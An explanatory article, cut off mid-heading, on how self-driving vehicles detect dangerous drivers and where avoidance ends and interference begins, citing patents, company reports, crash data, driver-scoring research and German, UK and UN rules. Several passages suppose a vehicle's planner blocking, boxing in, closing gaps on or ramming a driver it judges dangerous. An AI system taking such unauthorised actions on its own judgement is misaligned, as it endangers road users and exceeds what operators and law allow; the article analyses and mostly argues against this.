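# When a self-driving vehicle treats another driver as a threat: from avoidance to intervention, and the design limits between them

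## How a self-driving vehicle recognises a dangerous driver

A self-driving vehicle is a car or truck in which software does the steering, accelerating and braking. Robotaxis and driverless trucks now share public roads with people who speed, weave between lanes and follow too closely. When the software rates one of those people as dangerous, it usually responds with avoidance, changing the vehicle's own speed, position or route. This protects the vehicle even if the other driver never reacts. The same rating could in principle lead the vehicle to block the other car, force it to brake or strike it. Whether that can happen, and how designers can rule it out, depends first on how the vehicle rates other drivers.

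One example, with invented but ordinary numbers, shows the steps. A self-driving car is travelling along a motorway at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Forty metres ahead, another car travelling at 20 m/s drifts from side to side and keeps crossing the lane line.

### From sensor readings to brakes

The first step is perception, in which software turns raw sensor readings into a list of objects, each with a position, size and type. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, combines cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar captures three-dimensional shape, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar measures velocity and works through rain, fog or dust. For the weaving car, lidar would place the rear bumper 40 m away, radar would show the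 gap shrinking at 5 m/s, and a camera would show whether the driver is signalling.

A single snapshot cannot show weaving, so the next step, tracking, links successive detections of the same car to estimate its speed and direction. If each position reading is off by about 0.2 m, two readings a tenth of a second apart can give a sideways speed that is wrong by 2 or 3 m/s, which is more than the sideways speed of most lane changes. Readings spread over a full second reduce the error to 0.2 or 0.3 m/s. Radar measures speed directly, but only along the line of sight, and weaving is mostly sideways. The tracking software also has to recognise the car as the same one after losing sight of it. If a lorry hides the car for three seconds and the software then treats it as a new object, it loses the record of the car's weaving.

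The vehicle predicts several possible futures for each track and assigns each a probability. For the weaving car, these might be 70% that it stays roughly where it is, 25% that it slides fully into the next lane and 5% that it brakes hard. A history of drifting just widens the forecast, and nothing at this step requires a judgement about the driver.

The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, compares candidate paths against those forecasts. Staying behind is easy, since braking at 1.25 m/s² for four seconds slows the vehicle to 20 m/s and leaves 30 m between the cars. Overtaking is riskier. At a speed difference of 5 m/s, two normal-length cars are alongside for about two seconds, and a car sliding sideways at 1 m/s would cross the space between them in roughly the same time. A well-designed planner therefore waits or passes two lanes over. Control, the last step,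 turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats many times a second, so new readings soon correct a bad forecast.

Waymo's software follows this order, but its stages are less neatly separated. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes one component that fuses sensor data into objects and another, the World Decoder, that predicts what other road users will do and generates the vehicle's own trajectories. Engineers can train these parts together, while explicit outputs such as objects and road layout remain available for checking. Waymo explained in 2026 that a separate onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and serves as a backstop when a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. This layer should catch a path that runs into the weaving car. Whether it would catch a path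 that makes the weaving car brake depends on its limits, which Waymo lists in neither post.

### Three meanings of "threat"

In everyday speech, calling a weaving car a threat could mean that a crash is seconds away, that the driver is driving badly, or that the driver wants to do harm. Each of these judgements needs different evidence.

Collision risk is the danger of a crash in the next few seconds, computed from positions and speeds. Its most common measure is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed:

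time to collision = 40 m ÷ 5 m/s = 8 s

A companion measure is the deceleration the vehicle needs to avoid contact if the other car holds its speed. Seen from the weaving car, the self-driving vehicle approaches at 5 m/s, and a vehicle that brakes at a steady rate *a* uses up a distance of closing speed squared over 2*a* before the approach stops. Setting that distance equal to the gap gives:

required deceleration = (5 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 40 m) ≈ 0.3 m/s²

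A passenger would barely notice 0.3 m/s². Emergency braking on a dry road reaches 7 or 8. So at first sighting the weaving car, alarming as it may look, poses very little collision risk. That can change quickly:

| Situation | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First sighting | 40 m | 5 m/s | 8 s | 0.3 m/s² |
| The weaving car slows to 15 m/s | 40 m | 10 m/s | 4 s | 1.25 m/s² |
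| It cuts in 10 m ahead at 20 m/s | 10 m | 5 m/s | 2 s | 1.25 m/s² |
| It cuts in 10 m ahead at 25 m/s | 10 m | 0 m/s | none | 0 m/s² |

The slowing car and the car that cuts in at 20 m/s require the same braking, but the cut-in leaves half as much time to start braking, so both measures are worth computing. Both fail in the last row, where the closing speed is zero. They show no danger, although a 10 m gap at 25 m/s is only 0.4 seconds of travel and even slight braking by the car ahead would use it up. Both formulas assume that the other car holds its speed (the safe-distance formula, covered with the limits on the vehicle's actions, does not). They also apply only while the two cars are in line, so the weaving car's 8-second value disappears whenever it leaves the lane and returns when it drifts back.

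The vehicle can still estimate collision risk with little computation, from about a second of tracking. An error of 1 m/s in the closing speed would change the estimated time to collision from 8 seconds to 6.7 or 10, but a careful planner would respond the same way to all three.

Tailgating is a common case of a small gap with no closing speed, and Google's engineers measured it differently. *Detecting and responding to tailgaters* (Aula, Dolgov and Nemec, 2015), a patent that Google owned, identifies a tailgater by distance at low speeds and by time at higher speeds, presumably because a one-second gap is 25 m on a motorway but 2 m in a crawling queue, where 2 m is normal. The vehicle responds by changing its own driving, for example by adjusting its headway buffer.

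A driver-behaviour score rates how aggressive, distracted or impaired a driver seems, based on driving observed over time. If each drift of the weaving car takes four seconds, the vehicle would see only two drifts in the eight seconds before it caught up, and those could be a driver dodging potholes. A vehicle that had detected the same car at 200 m would have had another 32 seconds, enough to see eight more drifts, which would be hard to explain that way. Hanging back therefore gives the vehicle more time to watch the driver, as well as lowering the collision risk.

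Google filed for a US patent on this kind of rating on 21 February 2013. The application was published in August 2014, and Waymo received the patent in July 2019. *Driving mode adjustment* (Droz and Zhu, 2019) describes a computer on a self-driving vehicle that identifies a second vehicle as aggressively driven from an unsafe or unlawful action. The computer then determines the second vehicle's type, estimates its distance, and changes its own vehicle's control strategy based on all three. The European version, *A Method to Detect Nearby Aggressive Drivers and Adjust Driving Modes* (2018), has the same abstract.

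VICE's report on the application reproduced its list of telltale behaviours: speeding, driving too fast for the conditions, changing lanes excessively without cause, failing to signal before passing, tailgating, overusing the horn and flashing headlights too often at oncoming traffic. Some of these are harder to detect than others. Detecting speeding requires only an accurate speed measurement and a map that shows the limit. Detecting "excessive" lane changing requires counting lane changes over a stretch of road, and deciding whether they were "without cause" requires inferring the driver's reasons, which sensors can't detect directly. The self-driving vehicle would also keep further from a reckless lorry than from a reckless motorcycle, because the lorry can do more damage. VICE hoped this would not put the motorcyclist in more danger, which is a fair concern because giving one vehicle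 more room on a crowded road often leaves less for another.

The filing shows that Google had worked out the idea by 2013. Neither it nor a later patent document, *Knowledge Transfer for Early Unsafe Driving Behavior Recognition*, shows that any Waymo vehicle uses the method it describes. The later document addresses the shortage of viewing time. In its claims, a system receives a first set of data on a car, such as its offset from the lane centre and any swerving, and combines it with a second set until the total swerving passes a threshold. In the running example, a vehicle that received four recorded drifts when it first saw the weaving car would not have to start counting from zero.

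Hostile intent is much harder to establish than dangerous driving, because it concerns why someone drives as they do. (When engineers write about predicting "intent", they usually mean where a car will go next.) The weaving car's driver could be drunk, tired, reading a phone or trying to frighten the passengers behind. To identify hostility, the software would need to detect the other car responding to the self-driving vehicle by slowing when the vehicle slows, changing lane when it changes lane, and coming back after the vehicle has let it go. Detecting several such responses would probably take minutes rather than seconds, and a stranger on the same route home could still do some of these things.

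General Motors has applied for a patent on a system that would try to identify hostile people, mainly those on foot. According to AutoGuide's *General Motors Wants To Stop People Being Mean To Autonomous Vehicles*, the system would analyse a person's movement patterns and proximity to evaluate their intentions towards the vehicle. The examples of adversarial behaviour include deliberate violations of right-of-way, sudden movements designed to make the vehicle brake, tailgating by aggressive drivers, rude gestures and verbal provocation. The first two depend on intent, which is hard to judge from movement because a child running after a ball and a teenager testing the brakes move in nearly the same way. Gestures and shouting are better evidence of hostility, if the software reads them correctly, but many people who behave rudely pose no danger.

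A vision-language model, an AI system that processes images and text together, is better suited than radar to interpreting gestures. Waymo uses one, trained with Google's Gemini, to help with scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash site. Waymo reports that such models are too slow for real-time control and weak at spatial judgement, so faster components handle the immediate driving. The company does not describe using the model to detect hostility. If a developer did use one that way, its assessment would probably arrive after the faster components had dealt with the urgent part of the encounter.

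A threat classification is the vehicle's judgement, expressed as a label or a probability, that another road user is likely to cause harm. It could rest on any of the judgements above or on a mixture. A mixture is a concern because a single "threat" score doesn't show which judgement produced it. Hostile intent would seem to justify acting against a driver but has the slowest and weakest evidence, while collision risk has the best evidence but attaches no blame to anyone.

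### What vehicles on the road do about dangerous drivers

*Sharing the road with aggressive drivers*, from Aurora, a company that runs driverless trucks in the United States, shows the ordinary response. In the accompanying video, a car speeds, swerves between lanes and cuts in front of one of the company's trucks with less than 3.5 feet (about 1.1 m) of clearance. The truck slows just in time to avoid a collision. At that distance, a closing speed of only 1 m/s would mean contact in about a second, so the truck had no time to assess the driver's character, and it didn't need to. Aurora trained the software on how expert commercial drivers respond in similar situations, and software can learn to make room for a car that cuts in without labelling its driver. The company's caption uses the word "aggressive", which may or may not correspond to anything the truck computed.

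Aurora's other accounts fit this one. *Making space for aggressive drivers on the highway* describes a truck that had begun a lane change on I-45 near Houston when another driver suddenly moved for the same space. The truck paused, let the driver pass and then finished the lane change. In *Prioritizing Safety*, Beuse (2024) wrote that Aurora had prepared its system to perceive reckless drivers at both close and long range and to anticipate their actions when possible. In his example, a car cuts in and slams on its brakes, and the truck, having anticipated the cut-in, brakes at once. According to Aurora's general safety page, *Making roads safer with autonomy*, the system tracks aggressive vehicles, predicts their paths and adjusts its own speed and position.

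Waymo's statements from 2026 describe similar responses. When Waymo (2026) introduced its *Waymo World Model* in February, it showed a simulation that starts from a real event and in which its software evades a vehicle going the wrong way. KABC's *Waymo driverless car avoids crash on 10 Freeway in LA, video shows* (2026) reported that in May co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov posted footage of a robotaxi steering around a car that had hit a freeway wall and stopped in its path. Dolgov blamed street racing for the crash and said the robotaxi had "maneuvered defensively". To do so, the robotaxi needed to detect only an out-of-control car and an open way past it, not the street racing. In August, Waymo gave a vehicle suddenly cutting across three freeway lanes as an example of an event too rare and too dangerous to rehearse on real roads. In its simulator, the software can swerve or brake in response,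 and the surrounding simulated traffic reacts.

Waymo's benchmark for good driving also rewards software for getting out of the way, because the driver it models responds only by braking, swerving or both. *Introducing Waymo's New Reference Model for Human Collision Avoidance* (Waymo, June 2026) presents this benchmark, ReD, a model of how a careful and competent human avoids crashes, which Waymo developed with TU Delft. ReD simulates a driver who revises beliefs as a situation unfolds and copes with uncertainty about what others intend. Waymo uses it to assess its driving software, not to drive the cars.

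These are companies' accounts of their own products, and companies are unlikely to publish videos of failed manoeuvres. Crash reports give a less flattering picture. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and an injury or airbag deployment. Many of them involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Avoidance evidently has limits, since another driver's mistake can cause a crash even when the self-driving vehicle does everything right.

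At the end of Aurora's video, after the truck slows, the speeding car keeps veering right and nearly hits a vehicle in the next lane. Braking protected the truck but did nothing for the people in that vehicle. A person watching might well feel that the truck should be used to stop the driver. A planner could favour similar actions if its designers set it to minimise the danger that a reckless driver poses to everyone nearby, because closing a gap or holding the car behind the truck could then count as an improvement. This raises the question of whether judging another driver dangerous can lead a vehicle to act against that driver, either by design or as a by-product of what its planner optimises.

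## Telling avoidance from interference

Interference is a response that works by restricting another road user's movement or putting them at risk. The truck in Aurora's video would have interfered if it had moved across to hold the speeding car back. Ramming a car is easy to distinguish from dropping back from it, but some manoeuvres protect the vehicle while burdening other people. Designers have to sort these into avoidance or interference before deciding which ones a threat classification may trigger.

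Two questions do most of the sorting:

- The reaction question: would the response still protect if the other driver did not react to it?
- The burden question: how much risk or imposed braking does the response put on anyone? (Imposed braking is the deceleration that the vehicle's manoeuvre forces on another driver.)

Avoidance by definition protects without depending on the other driver's reaction, and good avoidance also puts little burden on anyone. If the protection does depend on a reaction, the response is a warning when the other driver can ignore it and be no worse off, as with a horn. Otherwise it is interference, such as closing a gap, which may lead to a crash if the other driver ignores it.

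Both questions are about effects, so an assessor can answer them without deciding what the software was "trying" to do. To answer the reaction question, an engineer can replay an encounter in a simulator with the other car's path fixed and check whether the vehicle still stays clear of it. To answer the burden question, the engineer lets the other drivers react and records how hard each has to brake. "Anyone" includes the driver behind and the cyclist in the next lane, as well as the dangerous driver.

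| Response | Protects without a reaction? | Burden on others | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slowing gently | Yes | Slight braking for the car behind | Avoidance |
| Changing lane | Yes | Small if the new lane has room | Avoidance |
| Taking another route | Yes, but not within seconds | Almost none | Avoidance |
| Hard braking | Yes, against a danger ahead | Can be severe for the car behind | Avoidance, sometimes at a high cost |
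| Swerving | Yes | Severe if someone is in the way | Avoidance, sometimes at a high cost |
| Sounding the horn | No | Small, though it can startle | Warning |
| Closing a gap | No | Forced braking or a crash | Interference |
| Boxing in | No, while the cars are moving | Forced braking with no way out | Interference |
| Ramming | Yes, if it disables the car | Severe for everyone nearby | Interference |

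Both questions are needed because ramming can pass the reaction question. A car spun into a barrier stops being a threat whatever its driver does. But ramming fails the burden question, and it works by causing harm.

### Braking, swerving and closing gaps

Hard braking is the most common difficult case. Suppose the self-driving vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s with another car 20 m behind it at the same speed, and the driver of that car takes one second to react. If the vehicle brakes at 7 m/s² until it stops, it covers about 44.6 m. The follower travels 25 m before touching the brake, which leaves 20 + 44.6 − 25 = 39.6 m to stop in:

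imposed braking = (25 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 39.6 m) ≈ 7.9 m/s²

That is about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. If the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the required deceleration rises to 11.5 m/s² and the follower hits the vehicle. If the vehicle had braked at 2 m/s² instead, a follower with a one-second reaction time would have needed only about 2.1 m/s².

So the burden depends heavily on whether the vehicle brakes harder than it needs to. When the weaving car cut in 10 m ahead at 20 m/s, the vehicle needed to brake at 1.25 m/s² to avoid contact. Braking at 2 m/s² would leave almost 4 m to spare, provided that the weaving car held its speed. A planner that has classified the driver as a threat might plan for a sudden stop and brake at 7 m/s² immediately. That could be the right choice with no traffic behind, but if another car is following closely, braking that hard makes a rear-end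 crash likely in order to avoid a crash in front that is only possible.

This kind of braking is still not interference under the definition, because it works by slowing the vehicle, and the follower's trouble is a side effect. The same braking becomes interference when it is aimed at a tailgater, because it protects nobody unless the tailgater backs off, so it fails the reaction question too. A vehicle can respond to a tailgater by leaving more room in front, so that any later braking can be gentle.

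American courts already recognise that the driver in front can be at fault in a rear-end collision, so a developer can't assume that the driver behind will always be blamed. Florida law presumes that the rear driver was negligent, but the judges in *Tozier v. Jarvis*, a Florida appeal case, listed circumstances that rebut the presumption, including an unexpected stop or sudden lane change by the vehicle in front (cited in D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022, *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*).

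Swerving raises the same problem for road users beside the vehicle. Under California's jury instructions, a driver is expected to swerve as well as brake if that would be a reasonable way to avoid a collision, and a Texas court has accepted that a driver may leave the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist. In both Texas examples, the danger is in the driver's path, and the question is whether the space beside it is free. If a motorcyclist is in that space, the swerve avoids the danger ahead by endangering the motorcyclist. An ordinary lane change can have a milder effect of this kind by making a faster car in the new lane slow down.

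Closing a gap can be risky even though it involves no contact and often no braking by the vehicle, because it works only if the other driver gives up, and many don't. AAA's *Aggressive Driving*, advice from the American motoring organisation, reports survey estimates of what drivers had done in the previous 30 days. About 34% had followed the car in front closely to stop someone merging, and 28% had merged even though another driver was trying to close the gap. These figures count drivers who said they had done so at least once, not how often a particular gap is contested, but they suffice to show that it would be unwise to design a planner that relies on the other driver yielding.

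Boxing in goes further by also removing the other driver's alternatives. A vehicle could do this without coming close to anyone, for instance by travelling slowly beside a lorry so that the car behind them can't pass. That car might barely have to brake. This is still interference because it works by restricting the other driver, but an assessor who measured only braking would miss it.

### What safety organisations tell human drivers

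Official advice on reckless drivers almost always favours avoidance. Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *Spot the unsafe driver* (2017) tells motorists to get out of the way, disengage and not challenge the other driver. If they can do so safely, they should note the vehicle's description, licence number and location and call 911. AAA tells drivers not to respond, to keep space around their vehicle and to call 911 if needed. It classes blocking a car that is trying to pass, and using brakes to "punish" someone, as aggressive driving, and gives ramming, sideswiping and forcing a driver off the road as examples of road rage.

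Some of the reasons behind this advice don't apply to software. A self-driving vehicle can't lose its temper and has no trouble avoiding eye contact. But the other driver can still get angry, and a robotaxi that blocks an angry person gives them another reason to be. AAA also points out that most bad drivers are rushed, distracted or upset and aren't thinking about how they affect others. A machine that estimates intent from a few seconds of movement has, if anything, more reason than a human to be cautious about assuming hostility.

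The Minnesota advice also cites a 2014 study by the state's traffic safety office, which found that high-risk drivers did not believe speeding was extremely dangerous, and that speeders feared getting caught more than crashing. If that is right, the threat of a collision is a poor way to make such a driver back off, and calling the police is a better one. The study was about speeding, so applying it to drivers who weave or tailgate is a reasonable guess.

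In one respect the advice is stricter than the burden question. AAA tells people never to make another driver change speed or direction. Taken literally, a planner with that rule could not join a busy motorway or slow for a red light with someone behind it. The rule is good for people because they will interpret it sensibly, whereas software needs to know how much is too much, which is why the burden question is a matter of degree. (Designers can give the planner a numerical cap on imposed braking.)

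### The duty of care, even to a reckless driver

Advice to disengage leaves open what a vehicle should do when it can't protect everyone. D'Amato and colleagues argue that this question can be resolved through the duty of care in existing American law, the obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. They treat traffic law and the case law around it as a social contract for driving. A vehicle owes the duty to each road user separately and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. They contrast this with an approach that minimises total harm, which would let the vehicle endanger a bystander if doing so reduced the total.

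They turn the principle into distances that a planner can use. Around the vehicle are three nested regions, which they call envelopes:

- The ride comfort envelope is the largest. Someone inside it may force the vehicle into braking that passengers find unpleasant.
- The duty of care envelope is the minimum distance that the vehicle owes to another road user. It depends on speed, road surface and what people can reasonably expect of each other.
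- The collision envelope is roughly the vehicle's own outline, plus a margin for sensor error.

The planner must not choose a path that it predicts would bring another road user inside the duty of care envelope, assuming others behave reasonably. If a road user enters anyway, or looks likely to, that road user becomes the "imminent hazard". The weaving car would become one if it cut in at 10 m.

From then on, the planner tries options in a fixed order. It first looks for a path that restores the proper distance to everybody and obeys the traffic code. If none exists, the car may stay too close to the imminent hazard for a while, but not to anyone else. If the planner also predicts a collision that no lawful path avoids, the car may break the traffic code, for example by crossing a double yellow line, as long as it is predicted to be driving lawfully again or in a safe state by the end of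 the manoeuvre. If no path avoids the collision, the car brakes and steers as hard as it can to reduce the impact, still without involving anyone else.

In the paper's example, a pedestrian steps out in front of the vehicle on a two-lane road. If the oncoming lane is empty, the vehicle may cross into it. If a car is coming, the vehicle must stay in its lane and brake, even though it will probably hit the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues accept that the rule prevents the vehicle from choosing the less harmful crash, but say it keeps people who weren't already involved out of the crash.

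Someone who wants to minimise total harm will find this hard to accept, since a glancing blow to a modern car could well injure nobody. The paper bases its position on rights and on the limits of prediction. According to the paper, vehicles can't accurately predict the results of a crash several seconds ahead, and crash optimisation can produce perverse targets, such as a cyclist who is hit because wearing a helmet makes them likelier to survive. The prediction argument is weaker when one outcome is clearly worse, as when the choice is between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a car's bumper. The rights argument doesn't depend on prediction. It matters more when the other driver is dangerous, and it protects that driver too, because the vehicle still owes a duty to a weaving driver as a road user.

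The principles therefore rule out most interference. If the reckless car is two lanes away and threatens someone else, the vehicle may not approach it, because that would bring a new person inside the envelope. If the reckless car is already too close, the planner has to try to restore the distance, which is the opposite of blocking or ramming.

They leave two gaps. Once a driver is the imminent hazard, the envelope no longer limits how close the vehicle may stay to them, except that the vehicle must seek to restore the distance within a "reasonable" time, which the paper does not quantify. And because an envelope is a distance, it would not catch the slow box described above, in which every car keeps a proper distance. Traffic rules on obstruction might catch that, or the reaction question would. The paper derives this proposal for engineers from American law, but no court has adopted it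 as a standard for self-driving vehicles.

### What German, UK and UN rules require

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The act requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority, and if it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. A driver-behaviour score might not count as a personal characteristic, since it describes conduct, but using it to decide who should bear a crash would rank people in much the way the ban is meant to prevent.

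The idea that uninvolved people deserve special protection comes from an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry. In 2017 it concluded that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in them. The commission's conclusion is guidance, but Germany's general traffic regulations are binding, and they are similar to the two questions. They forbid road users to endanger others or to obstruct them more than the circumstances make unavoidable, and they forbid the driver in front to brake hard without a compelling reason. This was the position in 2021, and a developer would need to check for later amendments.

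In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the safety standard at or above that of "careful and competent human drivers". UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published on 17 June, explains that this is higher than the standard of an average driver, since the average includes people who are careless, distracted or drunk. The difference matters here because bad habits are common. A third of American drivers may have closed a gap on somebody in the past month, but a planner that copied them would not be driving carefully.

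The consultation also contains ten draft principles. Under these, self-driving vehicles should behave predictably and seek to minimise risk to their occupants and other road users, without disproportionately increasing risk for any group. Both requirements count against blocking or ramming. But the vehicle should also seek to minimise the potential for harm when safety risks occur, and a developer could read that as permission to hold back a reckless driver to protect everyone else. The duties to minimise risk to other road users and to obey traffic law weigh against that reading, though no principle expressly excludes it. A sentence saying that the duty to minimise harm concerns the vehicle's own driving would remove the doubt.

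The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising parliamentary correspondence from June, gives late 2027 as the date for the full regulatory framework. The careful-and-competent standard is law, but the principles that spell out what it requires were still a draft when the consultation closed.

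The United Nations rules are newer. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. A United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives member countries six months to object to Regulation 185, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It fails if more than a fifth of them object. Regulation 26 needs domestic legislation in each country. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text as its own rules.

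Sidley quotes the January draft of the technical regulation, which says that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". When a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to reduce its severity. Ramming would plainly breach the ban on causing a collision, but closing a gap on a driver who then backs down would not, because no collision follows. The draft also sets no numerical limits that might prohibit closing the gap.

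A separate paragraph of Regulation 185, on unreasonable disruption of traffic, fits better. In April the UK proposed clarifying in the guidance that this paragraph allows normal interaction, such as joining from a slip road or slowing for traffic lights, even though others have to adapt their speed (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). As with the burden question, some imposed braking would count as part of driving. Assessors decide how much is unreasonable, and a blocking manoeuvre that delays the other driver by only a few seconds could be hard to prove unreasonable.

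### When the police slowed a car from in front

The best case for intervention is a real incident in California in 2018. Reason's *Tesla Driver Falls Asleep, Autopilot Keeps Driving* reproduces part of the *Los Angeles Times* account. Police officers saw that the driver of a Tesla Model S was asleep and worked out that the car was probably running on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. They called for backup, and a second police car blocked traffic from behind while the first pulled in front of the Tesla and gradually slowed down. The Tesla's cameras and software slowed it too, and it stopped several miles from where the officers had first encountered it.

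Pure avoidance would have been a poor choice here. If the officers had just dropped back, they would have been safe, but the driver would have carried on asleep. Slowing down in front of the Tesla fails the reaction question by design, because it stops the car only if the car responds. The burden was probably small. With invented figures, slowing from 30 m/s to a standstill over a minute takes a deceleration of only 0.5 m/s². If the Tesla had not responded, it would have taken about 11 seconds to reach a police car that started 30 m ahead, and the speed difference at contact would have been about 5.5 m/s. The officers could have pulled away at any point before that.

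So interference can be both gentle and right. Even if the officers were right to interfere, a self-driving vehicle that comes across a sleeping driver would lack three things they had, although it might seem to have the same reason to act.

The police had legal authority to make other drivers stop, which a robotaxi does not have. The new rules for self-driving vehicles make them subject to that authority. Draft guidance on the UN regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), says the system must have strategies to detect and respond to instructions from "road safety agents", such as an order to pull over. The British draft has a similar principle on emergency services.

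They also controlled the traffic, using the second car to keep other drivers away from the two vehicles slowing to a stop on a live road. A single self-driving car can't be both in front of the Tesla and behind it.

The police also believed that Autopilot was on, so they could expect the car to brake for an obstacle. A sleeping driver in an older car with no such system would have run into the police car. A self-driving vehicle might recognise a Tesla by its shape, but it could not tell from outside that Autopilot was engaged. A steady path in the lane is weak evidence of that, because attentive drivers steer steadily too.

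That conclusion holds for vehicles on the road today, but it could change. A fleet could send a second vehicle to hold traffic back, and cars could broadcast that they are driving themselves and that their driver has stopped responding. A legislature could grant limited authority to slow such a car, after deciding who would pay if the attempt went wrong. Most people would probably praise a motorist who safely stopped an unconscious stranger's car, and it is hard to see why the same act must be wrong for a machine that could do it as reliably. Until such changes are made, a self-driving vehicle can keep its distance and its operator can call the police, although the delay will matter on some occasion.

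Even with those changes, the precedent would apply to very few dangerous drivers. It worked because the Tesla's software was predictable and its driver was doing nothing. An aggressive driver can swerve around the car in front, pass it on the hard shoulder or hit it.

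## Setting a threshold for each response

A vehicle that keeps its distance from dangerous drivers should have a different threshold for each response, meaning the probability or score above which it may use that response. Dropping back delays the trip by a few seconds, so weak evidence that the other driver is dangerous is enough. Braking hard with a car close behind can cause a crash, so it requires much stronger evidence. To set these thresholds, the designer needs a number for how dangerous the other driver is and an estimate of how bad each kind of mistake would be.

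### How researchers score drivers

In *Classifying Driver Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2018), Cheung, Bera and colleagues set out to predict from a car's path alone how people would judge its driver. They used 45 minutes of recorded traffic on a 1,650-foot (about 500 m) stretch of Interstate 80 in California. The original video was poor, so they re-created the traffic in a game engine and coloured the car of interest red. One hundred people watched clips of the red car and used a seven-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to rate its driver on six behaviours: aggressive, reckless, threatening, careful, cautious and timid.

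The researchers then looked for measurements that would predict the ratings. They began with ten and used lasso, a statistical method that shrinks the weights of weak predictors to zero, to cut them to five:

- Lane following is the car's distance from the centre of its lane, with extra weight if it has recently been moving from side to side.
- Relative speed is how much faster the car travels than its neighbours, with nearby neighbours counting for more.
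- Gap is the distance to the car in front.
- Average speed is the car's own.
- Sideways jerk is how abruptly the car's sideways acceleration changes.

The researchers designed the lane-following and relative-speed measures themselves. A driver who sits steadily off-centre scores low on lane following, while one who drifts back and forth scores high. The measure excludes the moments around a completed lane change, meaning one after which the car stays in the new lane for a minimum time. For relative speed, a car doing 20 m/s that is 10 m from a neighbour doing 15 m/s adds (20 − 15) ÷ 10 = 0.5 to its score for every second it stays there. Faster neighbours add nothing.

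A linear formula turns the five measurements into each rating. For "aggressive" it is:

aggressive = 1.63 × lane following + 4.04 × relative speed − 0.46 × gap − 0.82 × average speed + 0.88 × sideways jerk − 2.58

The researchers rescaled each measurement using its 5th and 95th percentiles, so the weights are roughly comparable. Rushing past other cars counts about two and a half times as much as weaving. The minus sign on average speed makes sense when comparing cars with the same relative speed, since a fast car in fast traffic doesn't stand out. The weaving car in the running example is slower than the vehicle behind it, so its rating would depend mostly on its weaving.

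To test the formulas, the researchers left out each sample in turn and predicted it from the others. The average error ranged from 0.6 points for "cautious" to 0.94 for "reckless". One point is the difference between "somewhat agree" and "agree", so the score is precise enough for deciding how much room to leave but too coarse to justify a drastic response.

A more serious limitation is that the score predicts people's opinions of a driver. The study did not test whether drivers rated as threatening caused more crashes, so a rating of 6 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular probability of harm. To calibrate the score, a developer would have to record many encounters and count how often drivers with each score caused a collision or forced somebody into an emergency manoeuvre. Because collisions are so rare, most of the data would be near misses, which someone would have to define.

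Cheung, Bera and Manocha, in *Efficient and Safe Vehicle Navigation Based on Driver Behavior Classification*, then used the ratings in a planner. They found that a single underlying dimension accounted for 73% of the variation in people's ratings, and used it as a "safety score". The planner first discards any path that could lead to a collision. It then picks the path with the lowest total penalty from the rest, and the safety score affects the penalty for driving close to each neighbouring vehicle. This design needs no threshold, because the room the vehicle leaves changes gradually with the score, and the score influences only the vehicle's own path. The evidence comes from simulated scenes, such as one in which the vehicle changes lane to get away from a tailgater.

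In the printed equations, though, the safety score falls as a driver becomes more aggressive, and it can go below zero. If an engineer multiplied it into the cost exactly as printed, driving close to an aggressive driver could lower the cost, and the vehicle could approach the drivers it was meant to avoid. The published pictures show the vehicle avoiding aggressive drivers, so the researchers' own software presumably handled the sign differently. Anyone who rebuilds the scheme should test for this error.

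*University of Warwick studies effects of road rage on autonomous vehicles* (Brook-Jones, 2023) describes another approach, in which Warwick researchers asked participants driving in a simulator to recall memories that made them angry, and compared them with a control group. The angry drivers drove 5 km/h faster on average and made more mistakes, such as changing lane without indicating. An advantage of this approach is that the researchers knew which drivers they had tried to make angry.

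But 5 km/h is a small difference when calm drivers' speeds also vary. Suppose speeds in both groups have a standard deviation of 10 km/h (an invented figure). A speed 10 km/h above the calm average would then be only about 1.45 times as common among angry drivers as among calm ones. If 1 driver in 1,000 is angry, a driver seen at that speed would have about a 1.5 in 1,000 chance of being angry. A useful score would have to combine many weak signs like this.

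A more recent project does not label the other person. *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering* (Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a test vehicle the team built to respond to pedestrians whom its sensors detect late, for instance because something blocks the view. When the software predicts a collision, it generates a set of braking and steering manoeuvres and estimates the risk of each, allowing for uncertainty about where the pedestrian is and will go. The vehicle then carries out the manoeuvre with the lowest estimated risk. The researchers found that allowing for this uncertainty made the vehicle's decisions safer.

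This is a better model for emergencies than a driver-behaviour score, which is mainly useful earlier, when the vehicle still has time to leave more room.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

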